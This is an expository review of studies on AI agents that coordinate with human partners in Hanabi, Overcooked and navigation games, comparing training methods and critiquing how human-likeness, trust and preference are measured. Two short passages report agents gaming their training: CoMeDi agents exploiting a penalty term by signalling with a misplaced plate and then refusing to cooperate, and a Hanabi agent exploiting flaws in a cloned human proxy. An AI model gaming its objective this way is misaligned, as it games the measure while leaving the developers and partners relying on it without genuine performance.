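Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) point out in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* that off-belief learning succeeds by its own standard when agents from independent runs play well together, which doesn't imply that they will play well with humans. At the method's first level, the agent is also plainly unlike a human player because it ignores the purpose behind a hint.

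### Practising with a crowd

An agent can also avoid depending on one convention by practising with partners who follow many. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) did this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, with a two-stage method called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained self-play agents from different random starting points and saved copies of each at several stages of training. They then froze the copies and trained a new agent to get the highest average score across all of them.

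Partners trained from different starting points develop different conventions. The half-trained copies also wander about, pick up the wrong things and get in the way. An agent that has to make soup with all of them can't count on its partner to follow a routine, or even to be much help.

The researchers then had 114 people play short games of Overcooked with several kinds of agent. After every second game, the participants said which of their last two partners they preferred. When playing with people, agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play scored higher than self-play agents, agents trained in an ordinary population, and agents trained with a behaviour-cloned human partner, the approach that had done best in Carroll and colleagues' study. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agents to all three.

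This result counts against the idea that human data is the way to please human partners. Training with a collection of programs, many of them inept, prepared the agent better than training with a model of actual people. But the human model was built from a small set of recordings, and a single model can't represent the range of people an agent might meet. The result shows that a lot of variety can work better than a little human data, but not how a larger or more varied set of human recordings would compare.

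### Generating new partners

Even a large collection contains a limited number of partners. GAMMA, which Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) presented in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, uses the collection to generate more. It trains a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. One network compresses a record of someone's play into a short list of numbers, z. The other learns to predict that player's actions from z and the current situation. The researchers can then choose new values of z to create partners whose styles lie somewhere between those in the records, and train the agent with these partners.

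The records may come from trained agents, people or both. When the researchers have only a few human games, they identify the values of z that match those games and generate partners mostly from that region. GAMMA improved scores whether it learned from simulated players or human ones. Any human data shapes only the practice partners. The agent still earns its reward for soup, so it might train entirely with human-like partners and still not act like a human.

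Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, built on this with an agent called TALENTS, which tries to work out what style of partner it has. They sort the values of z into clusters, each of which stands for a style of play. In training, the agent knows which cluster its partner comes from and learns a suitable response. With a new partner it has to guess, so it gives each style a weight. After every action by the partner, it raises the weights of the styles that predicted the action well and lowers the others. It then evens out the weights slightly:

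w_new = (1 − α)w + α/K,

where K is the number of styles and α is a small constant.

The evening-out step matters because people change what they are doing. Suppose each action has a probability of 0.8 under one of two styles, A and B, and 0.2 under the other. In the simplest version of the method, the agent multiplies each style's weight by the probability of the observed action under that style, then rescales. After five actions typical of A, the weights are 1,024 to 1 in favour of A, and it takes six actions typical of B before B has the larger weight. With the evening-out step and α = 0.1, two are enough. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a simulated game, a version of TALENTS without the step failed to detect the change and earned less in the second half.

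*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a longer account of the same work, describes the study with people in more detail. The researchers recruited 119 participants online for a busier version of Overcooked, with two recipes, time limits on orders and bonuses for fast delivery. Each person was given one of three kitchens and played one four-minute round with each of three agents: TALENTS, a GAMMA agent and a "best-response" agent trained on the original collection of partners without any generated ones. None of the agents had learned from human data. The researchers slowed them all to human speed, because people managed only three or four actions in the time an agent could take ten.

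Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. Trust ratings differed across the three agents overall (p = .04). People trusted TALENTS significantly more than the best-response agent, but the study reports no significant difference between TALENTS and GAMMA. Ratings of how fluently the team worked followed the same pattern. Li and colleagues write that people prefer TALENTS to the baselines for fluency and trust, but their tests support this only for the best-response agent.

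TALENTS and GAMMA had both practised with generated partners. The main difference was that TALENTS also tried to identify its partner's style, which raised the score without clearly raising trust. A real difference in trust might have gone undetected because the sample was small. The researchers dropped inactive players and people who failed attention checks, and their statistics suggest that only about 64 people remained in the trust analysis. The questionnaire had no question about human-likeness.

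### Looking for conventions that clash

Training partners from different random seeds doesn't guarantee that they will behave differently, since several runs may find much the same way of dividing the work. Rewarding partners for choosing different actions doesn't reliably fix this either. For example, two cooks may take different routes to the same pot, but anyone who can work with one of them can work with the other.

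Sarkar and colleagues therefore define a new convention by its failure to work with the old ones. Their method, CoMeDi, trains conventions one after another. Each new policy π maximises

J(π, π) − αJ(π, π*) + βJ_M(π, π*),

where π* is the earlier convention that π works with best. The first term rewards scoring well in self-play and the second penalises scoring well with π*.

Without the third term, agents learn to exploit the second. An agent might open the game by putting a plate in a strange place, where its copy would pick it up. If the partner doesn't pick it up, the agent treats the partner as a stranger and stops cooperating. This gives the agent the low score with strangers that the second term rewards, even though it cooks in exactly the same way as an earlier agent.

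The third term, J_M, discourages this by starting some games with a random mixture of moves from both conventions, then switching without warning to normal self-play, where the agent needs to score points. An agent that has already given up because of a misplaced plate loses those points. In a simple test game, two players move along a line, and stepping off the end brings a large penalty and ends the game. Agents trained without J_M stepped off in 16% of games with the earlier convention, while agents trained with it did so in none.

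For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues generated eight conventions and trained a single agent to play well with itself while also imitating all eight. They compared it with three other agents. One used the same method without J_M. Another, ADAP, learned from eight partners that had been rewarded merely for acting differently from each other, and the last learned by self-play. The 25 participants, whom the researchers recruited online, played two 40-second rounds with each agent in each of two kitchens. On average, the teams delivered this many soups:

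| Agent | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| CoMeDi without J_M | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| ADAP | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |

CoMeDi's lead over all three was statistically significant in both kitchens. The wrong kind of variety seems to help little, since ADAP did only slightly better than self-play in one kitchen and worse in the other. Eight other people played in person with an expert human and averaged 3.25 soups in Coordination Ring. The researchers conclude that CoMeDi surpassed human-level performance, but the difference was only just significant (p = .045), and the comparison used one expert and a small, separate group of players.

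### Varying the kitchen as well

All these agents trained in the same kitchens where they later played with people. Zhang and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), varied both the kitchen and the partner. They trained self-play agents across a huge number of computer-generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions, as in Fictitious Co-Play. They then trained a new agent across the same range of kitchens, with the saved versions as its partners. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's actions.

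Each of the 73 participants played in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, with six agents in random order. The agents included CECP, CoMeDi and one trained by Fictitious Co-Play. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had. Participants rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the other agents.

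Zhang and colleagues had some reason to call the agent adaptable. They could roughly estimate the human player's experience from the network's internal activity. The agent also adjusted its behaviour to the skill of simulated partners. In Coordination Ring, when one pot held two onions and the other held one, it preferred to complete the fuller pot if its partner was a beginner, so that at least one soup got started. With a skilled partner, it put its onion in the nearer, emptier pot and relied on the partner to help fill it.

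CoMeDi had the most varied practice partners but did not produce the best agent. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners' choices differed in the same situations, and CoMeDi's partners scored 0.43, compared with 0.30 for CECP's. The prediction task or the variety of kitchens must account for part of CECP's success.

Another recent method, from *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, creates variety by penalising practice partners for entering certain situations, so they have to find ways to avoid them. Its agent trained for 30 million steps, a hundredth of what CECP used. With human partners, it had the best scores in all five standard kitchens and the highest ratings for smooth coordination, though the comparison didn't include CECP.

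*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a record of its recent games with the same partner. The agent learns from examples of how a well-matched agent responded to partners with hidden preferences, such as for a particular ingredient or job. The people who played with it found it more adaptive and reliable than the alternatives and preferred it as a collaborator. Like CECP and the state-blocking agent, it learned from simulated partners.

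### Did the best agents seem the most human-like?

Participants in the CoMeDi study rated each agent on a seven-point scale for statements such as "The AI's actions were human-like" and "I trusted the AI agent in making good decisions", and said whether they would like to work with it again. In Coordination Ring, CoMeDi had the highest score and the best rating on every statement, including those on human-likeness and trust, although it was trained without human data.

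People may have trusted CoMeDi because it played well rather than because it seemed human. It served more soup than the other agents and blocked people less, and either would be a good reason to trust it. After a game that went well, a person may also rate a partner highly on everything, including human-likeness. One participant wrote that the agent "adapted to my moves like he can see into the future", which praises its play but doesn't describe an ordinary human cook.

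Players also read motives into the agents' movements in other comments. In Cramped Room, one player liked the self-play agent because it waited for the player to fetch a plate and deliver the soup, and wrote, "This AI trusted me more than the others." Another thought the same agent was slow to make decisions.

Sarkar and colleagues also looked for human conventions in how people played, by training a classifier to tell which of CoMeDi's eight conventions best fitted a given moment. They did not compare the agents with pairs of humans. In Coordination Ring, the classifier found a clear match in slightly under half of 5,000 moments from games with people. Of the 25 players, 20 most often matched the first convention, the ordinary self-play policy, yet the self-play agent had the lowest score of the four agents.

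If the classifier is right, knowing the convention that most people favour is not enough to make a good partner. Nobody stuck to one convention throughout, and the self-play agent had practised only one. However, the classifier was applied only to people who were playing with CoMeDi, so some may have been following its lead rather than their own habits.

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants how human-like each agent's actions were. Their discussion of the survey covers adaptability, frustration and interference but not human-likeness, so it doesn't show whether the highest-scoring agent seemed the most human. Neither this study nor CoMeDi's describes training any of its agents on recordings of people, so neither could test whether human data makes an agent seem more human to its partner.

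## How are human-likeness, trust and willingness to collaborate measured?

Researchers can use records of play alone to measure how closely an agent's behaviour matches that of people. They need human participants to find out whether people see the agent as human-like, trust it or want to keep working with it. Participants' answers depend on the exact question and the conditions in which they encountered the agent.

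### Matching human moves

The simplest measure of behavioural human-likeness is *action agreement*. Researchers take a situation from a recorded human game and check whether the agent's most likely action is the one the person took. Dizdarević and colleagues measured action agreement for the human proxies they built to test Hanabi agents. In two-player games, the proxies' most likely action matched the human's move 63% of the time. Some disagreement is expected because a Hanabi player often has several sensible moves. The human's move was among a proxy's two most likely actions 82% of the time, and among its four most likely 95% of the time.

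Counting how often the agent's move matches the human's ignores how confident the agent was. The average negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the human's move takes this into account. The proxies scored 0.54, the score an agent would get by giving every human move a probability of e^−0.54, or about 58%. An agent trained as a partner for a cloned human scored 10.82, which corresponds to about 0.002%, yet it played well with the proxies, averaging 19.41 points. When an agent is almost certain of its own choice, it gives every other move a tiny probability, so a few disagreements can dominate the average. This measure can therefore make a confident agent look less human-like than it is.

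An agent that predicts human moves well isn't necessarily a good partner either. A clone trained only on the two-player games the researchers released predicted human moves better than any other contestant in the two-player test, but averaged just 2.12 points with the proxies. In the prediction test, the clone always started from a situation that people had reached, but in a real game, one strange move of its own could lead to a situation unlike any in its training data.

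Researchers can also compare overall habits, such as how often players give hints. In the recorded two-player games, people gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they had a token available, and the two proxies did so on 45% and 48%. This check is useful but weak, because an agent could give hints as often as people do but use them to convey something different.

### Comparing paths across a room

In a movement task, it makes more sense to compare routes than key presses, because two people can press slightly different keys and still take the same route. In *Navigational Behavior of Humans and Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rigoli, Patil and colleagues (2021) compared the routes of 192 people and 20 agents at Macquarie University. Each had to cross a simulated room, 40 metres square, and reach a target without hitting any obstacles. The agents learned without human data, from a reward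 for reaching the target and a penalty for hitting an obstacle or running out of time.

A route counted as "preferred" if at least 10% of a group's paths followed it. People and agents had the same preferred routes in 73% of the 108 combinations of obstacles, start and target. People had more than one preferred route in 42% of the combinations, and agents did in 28%.

Rigoli and colleagues also divided the room into strips 20 centimetres wide and marked where the middle 95% of human paths crossed each one. On average, 98.45% of the agents' mean path lay within this band. The researchers conclude that the agents' movements were "relatively indistinguishable" from people's.

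That conclusion is too strong, because the band is widest where people's paths differ most. If half of them pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the band covers the pillar, and a path straight through the pillar would count as human-like. The average sideways distance between pairs of paths is more informative. It was two to three times as large between two people's paths as between two agents' paths. The agents generally took routes that a person might take, but their routes varied far less.

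None of these measures includes timing. They can't distinguish someone who stops for three seconds to think from someone who takes the same path without stopping, although a partner would notice the difference.

### Can people tell an agent from a person?

In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a human. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu et al., 2021) adapted the idea to a 3D video game. Sixty Microsoft employees watched pairs of short videos in which a character runs to a target, and chose the one they thought was more likely to show a human player. Half of the judges compared people with a "hybrid" agent, which received a coarse depth image of the scene as well as numerical data such as the direction of the target. These judges picked the human 84% of the time. The other half compared people with a "symbolic" agent, which received only the numerical data,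 and picked the human 77% of the time. Both agents reliably reached the target, so skill alone didn't make them look human.

Both groups also compared the agents with each other. On average, judges chose the hybrid agent as more human-like 78% of the time in the hybrid group and 62% of the time in the symbolic group. The researchers had matched the videos across the groups, so they suspect that the other videos people saw affected their judgement. If so, a human-likeness rating from one study can't be compared directly with a rating from another.

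Devlin and colleagues also trained programs to judge human-likeness. The best were 85% accurate at telling people from agents, but all of them were poor at predicting which of two agents people would find more human-like. Developers need that prediction to know whether a new version of an agent is more human-like than the last.

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) built an agent that passed the test. They took the hybrid agent, added penalties for swinging the camera, bumping into walls and moving too slowly, and let it turn by smaller angles. The median judge picked the human over each of the two older agents 83% of the time, but over the new one only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. None of the changes involved training on recordings of people, so an agent can evidently look human without being built from human data.

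Under their rule, an agent passes if the 95% confidence interval for the median judge's accuracy includes 50%. An explicit rule is an improvement, but failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none. Having fewer judges widens the interval, which makes it easier for an agent to pass. The number of judges doesn't seem to explain this result, since the new agent had 92 and the older ones had 50 each. The new agent also still passed when the researchers repeatedly drew samples of 50 from its 92 judges.

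The judges in the study by Milani and colleagues also explained their choices, most often mentioning smooth movement, a clear sense of purpose and an appropriate response to the surroundings, such as staying on a path. The less accurate judges were more likely to treat smooth movement as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected machines to move perfectly. A rating of human-likeness therefore depends partly on what the judge thinks machines are like. *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* (Zuniga, Milani and colleagues, 2022) likewise analysed hundreds of judgements to find out what people consider human-like.

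Judgments of human-likeness also depend on how the judge interprets the question. When asked "Which video navigates more like a human would in the real world?", one judge objected that a real person would be hurt by jumping from such a height, and another thought that bumping into a wall was typical of a distracted player. Of 53 sampled explanations, 11 were clearly about how people play video games, two were clearly about how people move in real life, and 40 could have been about either. The statement "The agent's actions were human-like", which researchers have used in Overcooked studies, has the same problem. A participant might compare the agent with a person in a kitchen or with a person holding a game controller.

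These judges only watched, whereas someone who plays with an agent can test it, for example by getting in its way, but also has a task to do. Milani and colleagues mention earlier research in which players judged their partners during a game, and some focused on the game and others on the judging.

### Asking about trust and looking for signs of it

The quickest way to measure trust is to ask a single question. In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) had 30 people defend cities from falling missiles with the help of several agents. The agent aimed and the participant fired, but the participant could take over the aiming at any time. After each 90-second round, participants rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11. Researchers can repeat such a short question often enough to track how trust changes. However, a low rating doesn't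 show whether the person doubts the agent's skill, its consistency or its goals.

Longer questionnaires can separate such judgements. Many studies include a scale for *fluency*, or how smoothly the partners' actions fit together. The roboticist Guy Hoffman developed widely used measures of it, including questionnaires and timings such as how long each partner stands idle. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* used separate questionnaires for fluency, trust, coordination, satisfaction and workload. Fluency may well lead to trust, but they are different things, since a cook could work smoothly beside someone she wouldn't trust to run the kitchen.

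Researchers can check these answers against participants' behaviour. Daronnat and colleagues recorded how long participants controlled the aiming themselves and treated more time as a sign of less reliance on the agent. This time had a correlation of −0.80 with the trust ratings, so participants who reported more trust tended to let the agent do more of the aiming.

That link is strong, but the agents ranged from a flawless one to some that hit only about 30% of the missiles on their own. Poor aim would both lower the ratings and force people to step in. A player who sees the crosshair in the wrong place will move it, whatever she thinks of the agent in general. The measure also works only in tasks where one partner can take over from the other, which Overcooked doesn't allow. Other options include the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, a longer questionnaire, and a button that players press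 when their partner makes a questionable move.

### Which partner would people choose?

The most direct way to find out which partner people prefer is to ask them. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) asked participants for their preference on a five-point scale after every two rounds of the coin-collecting game Coins. Such a *stated preference* has no consequences for the participant, and she may give the answer she thinks the researchers want.

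Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, used a *forced choice*. Each participant played a game of catching moving targets with two of five agents, and had to pick one as the better partner. This prevents neutral answers, but it doesn't show how strong the preference is or whether the participant liked either agent.

No participant in such a study compares all the agents, so researchers need a way to combine the choices. The Bradley–Terry model gives each agent X a number U_X, its *utility*, and assumes that

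ln[P(X chosen over Y) / P(Y chosen over X)] = U_X − U_Y.

Suppose that 100 people compare agents A and B, and 75 choose A. The odds in favour of A are 3 to 1, so U_A − U_B = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Another 100 people compare B and C, and 60 choose B, so U_B − U_C = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Adding these gives U_A − U_C ≈ 1.50. The model therefore predicts that about 82% of people would choose A over C (odds of 4.5 to 1), although nobody has compared the two.

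This prediction would fail if a third group of 100 people compared A and C and only half chose A. No set of utilities would then fit all the results well. People might be judging different pairs by different criteria, such as speed for one pair and courtesy for another.

To look for reasons behind the choices, Mayer and colleagues replaced each utility in the model with a weighted sum of features, such as the agent's score, how often it took a target the person was after, and how strongly the person agreed that "The bot was fun to play with". If fun were the only feature in the example above, and people rated A two points higher than B, the weight on fun would be 1.10/2 = 0.55. Each extra point would then multiply the odds of being chosen by e^0.55, or about 1.7. These weights don't prove what causes a preference, because someone who already likes an agent may rate it as more fun for that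 reason.

McKee and colleagues also measured *partner choice*. After one round of Coins, 301 people chose whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. The researchers carried out each choice and paid a bonus for points, so the decision had consequences. The choice is therefore a *revealed preference*, and of all these measures it comes closest to willingness to collaborate.

This measure's weakness is that the result depends on the alternative. Choosing the agent over playing alone doesn't mean the person would choose it over another agent. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, where a cook can't make soup alone, almost any partner would be better than none. The rewards matter too. In the usual rules of Coins, one player can make the other lose points. McKee and colleagues raised all the rewards so that nobody could lose points, because people react more strongly to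 losses than to equal gains.

### How study design changes the answers

Participants may behave differently if they know that their partner is a program. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) hid partners' identities in a Hanabi experiment with 56 people. Each person played with a human expert, a baseline agent trained with a model cloned from human play, and the new agent. Everyone had a random username and there was no chat. The agents also paused for longer when several moves were almost equally good, so that their timing wouldn't give them away. In a separate experiment, experts played up to 20 games and always knew which agent they were playing with. Hiding a partner's identity keeps attitudes to AI from affecting the results, but outside the laboratory people usually know when they are working with a program.

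Expertise made a large difference in the blind experiment. The average scores were as follows, leaving out two newcomers to the game:

| Participants | With a human expert | With the baseline agent | With the new agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The groups were small, but experts did best with another expert, while beginners did better with either agent. A study that recruited only one of these groups could misjudge how agents compare with human partners. Expertise may matter less for simpler judgements. Milani and colleagues found that people familiar with video games were no better than others at telling agents from humans, perhaps because everyone knows what walking and running look like.

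Researchers also have to decide how many agents each person meets. If everyone meets all of them, researchers can compare each person's ratings across agents, so the study needs fewer people. But an average agent may look good after a bad one, and people may get tired or learn the game as they play. In McKee and colleagues' first two experiments, about 100 people each met all four agents over 12 rounds. In the partner-choice experiment, each person met only one agent, which is more like meeting a new partner in everyday life but needed three times as many participants.

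Short sessions mainly capture first impressions. Daronnat and colleagues kept theirs to about an hour to avoid tiring people. They suggest that more time with an agent might help people match their trust to what it can do, but that too much time might make them complacent. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, experts averaged 16.9 points in a single game with the baseline agent and 21.2 over repeated games. Practice may explain some of the gain, but in the repeated games the experts also knew which agent they were playing with, and the researchers paid them for every point.

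TALENTS slowed its cooking agents down. Otherwise, an agent might have earned a high score and good ratings simply by moving faster than any person could. TALENTS notes that the slowdown may have made it harder for the agents to plan ahead, so a slowed agent isn't necessarily as capable as the original.

### Can a program stand in for the human partner?

Studies with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so many researchers test their agents with human proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues offer a standard set of these proxies for Hanabi in their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. They first cloned human play from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games, then improved the clones through human-regularised self-play.

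The second step made the proxies much more reliable. The two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of their games with copies of themselves, compared with 0.1% or less for the finished proxies. But the proxies' agreement with human moves fell by three and eight percentage points. The researchers keep the proxies on their own server and give each entrant a single run of 1,000 games, which makes it hard to tailor an agent to them.

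Off-belief learning, which uses no human data, had the best two-player result, with 21.04 points. Fictitious Co-Play, which people had liked in Overcooked, averaged only 14.01. But the proxies' training data came only from players who share one family of conventions, so these scores are weak evidence of how the agents would do with a beginner. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate validation would be to have people play with the proxies, and they leave this to future work. A proxy also has no opinion of its partner, so it can help estimate a team's score but not a person's trust.

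Hu and colleagues' baseline agent shows that testing with a proxy for human partners can be misleading. The agent averaged 23.19 points with the cloned human it had trained with, but only 16.73 with the 56 real people. The researchers suspect that it had learned to exploit flaws in the clone. The clone also played better than the people it copied, averaging 19.72 points with itself, while the human games in its training data averaged 15.88. It always played the move it predicted a human was most likely to make, which would leave out many of people's occasional blunders.

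This is an extreme case, because the agent had trained with the same clone. The error can also go the other way. Carroll and colleagues' proxy made the self-play agents' disadvantage look larger than it was with real people.

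## Do people trust agents built on human play more than self-taught ones?

In three studies, people played Hanabi with both kinds of agent, without being told which was which, and rated them. In two of the studies, people rated a rule-based agent that draws on human play well above a deep reinforcement learning agent. In the third and largest, some of the best-rated agents had learned without any human data. A fourth study, which used a video game and a robot, compared agents trained with and without human demonstrations. In all four studies, the agents also differed in other ways, so it is hard to tell how much the use of human play affected the results.

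### A preference that the score did not explain

In 2021, Siu and colleagues compared the strongest available rule-based and self-taught Hanabi agents. SmartBot, the rule-based agent, follows hand-written rules that include common human conventions, and it averaged 23.0 points in self-play. Other-Play learned through self-play with randomly relabelled colours and had achieved the best results of any agent when paired with unfamiliar programs. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it more because, unlike SmartBot's rules, its training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners.

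Each of the 29 participants played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers varied the order and never said which agent was which. After each game, participants rated 12 statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions" and "I do not trust the agent". At the end, they compared the "first" and "second" agents directly. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the top scorer won another worth $50, which gave participants some incentive to score well.

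The agents' scores with people did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). This doesn't prove that the agents were equally good, because individual results varied widely. One player's three-game totals with the two agents differed by 57 points out of a possible 75. That player did better with SmartBot, but the four players with the next largest differences all did better with Other-Play.

The direct comparisons gave much clearer results. On average, participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also thought it was more reliable, played better and had a better grasp of the game. All seven differences were statistically significant. Only mental workload showed no clear difference, and the comments suggest this was because some people found Other-Play undemanding once they had given up on working with it. One player said, "At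 this point, I don't know what the point is," after it failed to act on several hints.

People didn't necessarily prefer the agent they scored higher with. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice. Their three-game totals were 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Yet all three gave the strongest possible answer in favour of SmartBot when asked which agent they preferred playing with.

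After individual games, the 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding than the ten novices did. These gaps were larger than one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of the answers. The two groups' ratings of SmartBot did not differ significantly, and novices rated the two agents about the same.

Siu and colleagues suggest that experts make decisions by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this difficult. They note that more experienced players scored significantly higher with SmartBot but not with Other-Play. This is weak evidence, because the correlations between experience and score were close, at 0.25 and 0.19. But experts know what a hint would normally mean, so they have more reason than novices to be annoyed when a partner ignores that meaning.

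The evidence about trust is weaker than that for preference. When participants rated "I do not trust the agent" after each game, neither the agent nor the participant's experience made a significant difference. A difference in trust appeared only when participants compared the two agents at the end. A direct comparison can reveal a difference too small to show up in separate ratings, but it can also let a general dislike of one agent affect every answer.

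The study became better known through a news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where many of the researchers worked. The article reported that all 29 participants said they clearly preferred the rule-based agent. The text of the paper reports only that the average answers differed significantly from the midpoint of the scale, which could happen even if several people preferred Other-Play. A unanimous preference also seems unlikely because novices rated the two agents similarly.

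The laboratory's article also includes comments from participants. One evidently preferred SmartBot, which they thought was dumb but workable, to Other-Play, which seemed to understand the rules but not to play as part of a team. Another was so stressed by Other-Play's moves that they got a headache.

Other-Play's training may not have removed all of its private conventions. Siu and colleagues note that some Other-Play agents use a colour hint to tell their partner to discard the fifth card, which a human could learn only by watching many games. People who play Hanabi seriously usually agree on conventions beforehand and review their games afterwards. Hu and colleagues report that many advanced players mostly play with people they know, so that they can discuss and improve their strategies. Neither Other-Play nor SmartBot allowed this kind of discussion, but SmartBot started with some conventions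 that an experienced player would recognise.

### Self-taught agents that people liked

The difference between SmartBot and Other-Play might not hold for rule-based and learned agents in general. In 2025, Siu and colleagues tested eight agents with 241 people. Each person played four games with each of two agents, and the first game with each agent didn't count. The researchers again hid the agents' identities. They paid participants a dollar for every point of their average score, a much stronger incentive than in the earlier study.

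Three of the eight agents were rule-based: SmartBot; HolmesBot, which also makes inferences about its own hand; and RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random. The other five had learned by reinforcement learning: Other-Play; Any-Play, a related agent whose training rewarded variety; and three versions of off-belief learning, the simplest of which takes hints literally.

After the games with each agent, participants rated statements about it. The researchers added up the answers to six statements to get a teamwork rating with a maximum of about 35. These covered good teamwork, whether the participant understood the agent and the agent understood the participant, trust, predictability, and whether the team would do well in future. Trust therefore made up only about a sixth of the rating.

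The off-belief agents were among the best rated, although they had learned without human data, so people can evidently like a learned agent that isn't built on human play. Siu and colleagues conclude that people can prefer learned partners to rule-based ones.

SmartBot lost most of its advantage over Other-Play, and the two received similar teamwork ratings. Siu and colleagues write that this largely agrees with earlier findings, but their own 2021 study had found a strong preference for SmartBot.

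The players' experience could explain the change. Most participants in 2021 considered themselves experienced, and the dislike of Other-Play came mainly from them. In 2025, only 93 of the 241 people rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7, and a large number chose 1. People who don't know the game's conventions gain little from a partner that follows them. They may also get on well with an agent whose hints have only their literal meaning, which would help explain the off-belief agents' success. Siu and colleagues did not break down the 2025 ratings by experience, so this explanation is a guess.

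The researchers could not test the agents most relevant to the question, Hu and colleagues' human-regularised agent and a clone of human players, because their developers had not released them, citing difficulties over purchased human data. The human element in SmartBot is a set of conventions that a programmer wrote down, which may have little in common with what a network would learn from thousands of human games.

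Siu and colleagues also point out a limitation of learning from such games. People may play differently when they stop trusting a partner, for example by putting in less effort, and games between people who get on well are unlikely to contain many examples of this. An agent trained on them may therefore be least prepared for a human partner who has just stopped trusting it, like the players who gave up on Other-Play in 2021.

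### What went with a good rating

Siu and colleagues looked for a measure that developers could use, without human participants, to predict whether people will like an agent. They had the agents play with each other, calculated several statistics for each agent, and compared these with the teamwork ratings. The correlations below exclude RandomBot because it was an outlier that distorted many of the results.

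| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating |
| --- | --- |
| Variety of the agent's actions | 0.301 |
| Score with agents trained by the same method | 0.234 |
| Score of the human and the agent together | 0.203 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.168 |
| How often it plays a card it knows is playable | 0.166 |
| Score with agents made by other methods | 0.047 (not significant) |
| How often it discards a card it knows is playable | −0.200 |

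People tended to rate their partner higher when their team scored more, but the link was weak, even though points were the whole aim of the game and participants earned money for them. The correlation was 0.203, which means that a linear relationship with score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings (0.203 squared).

An agent's cross-play score with agents made by other methods had no significant link to people's ratings. Other-Play and Any-Play had the highest of these scores, averaging over 16 points, but people rated them lower than the off-belief agents. This is a problem for developers who use cross-play instead of testing with people.

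The measure of variety is the *entropy* of the agent's actions,

H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x),

where p(x) is how often the agent takes action x. A Hanabi player has 20 possible actions in the two-player game: playing any of five cards, discarding any of five, and giving any of ten hints. An agent that always discarded the same card would have an entropy of 0, and one that used all 20 actions equally often would have an entropy of ln 20, or about 3.00. HolmesBot had 2.56 and the off-belief agents had between 2.76 and 2.82. RandomBot had the most varied actions of all, with 2.91, and the worst ratings. Variety therefore can't be what people value in itself. It may simply be a sign that an agent chooses between playing, discarding and hinting as the situation requires.

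Another statistic, *instantaneous coordination*, had a slightly stronger link to the ratings, with a correlation of 0.332. It measures how much one player's action reveals about the partner's next action. The fitted relationship was a curve, with the best ratings in the middle of the range. The off-belief agents had coordination scores between 0.16 and 0.33, compared with 0.02 for RandomBot and 0.45 for HolmesBot. A partner has to respond to some hints to be useful, but it may be neglecting the longer plan if it responds to every hint immediately.

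These correlations are much less certain than a study of 241 people might suggest. Each statistic from the games between agents has one value per agent, so excluding RandomBot leaves only seven values. Three of those seven agents came from the same training method, and almost anything that sets the off-belief agents apart from the rest would correlate with the ratings, whether or not people noticed it.

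The comparison with the human team's score isn't quite fair either. Siu and colleagues emphasise that an agent's results with other programs predicted its ratings better than its results with people did. But the human team's score comes from a few games, so it depends partly on the luck of the deal, which an average over many games between agents smooths out. The figure of 0.234 also covers only the five learned agents, because a rule-based agent has no separately trained versions to play with.

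### Moves that look wrong

The agents' mistakes give a more concrete idea of what people disliked. Siu and colleagues added a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable" and deliberately gave no examples of questionable moves. They then looked for two kinds of move that are plainly bad in the short term: discarding a card when the information available to the agent shows it could be played, and playing a card when that information shows it will cost the team a life.

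Of the button presses that followed a play, 43% came after the agent played a card that its information showed was unplayable. Of those that followed a discard, 13% came after the agent discarded a card that its information showed was playable. Both mistakes were rare when the agents played with each other. No agent except RandomBot made such a play on more than about 1.2% of its turns, or such a discard on more than about 0.5%. These moves probably attracted more than their share of complaints, although they may have been more common in the games with people. RandomBot may also account for some of the button presses.

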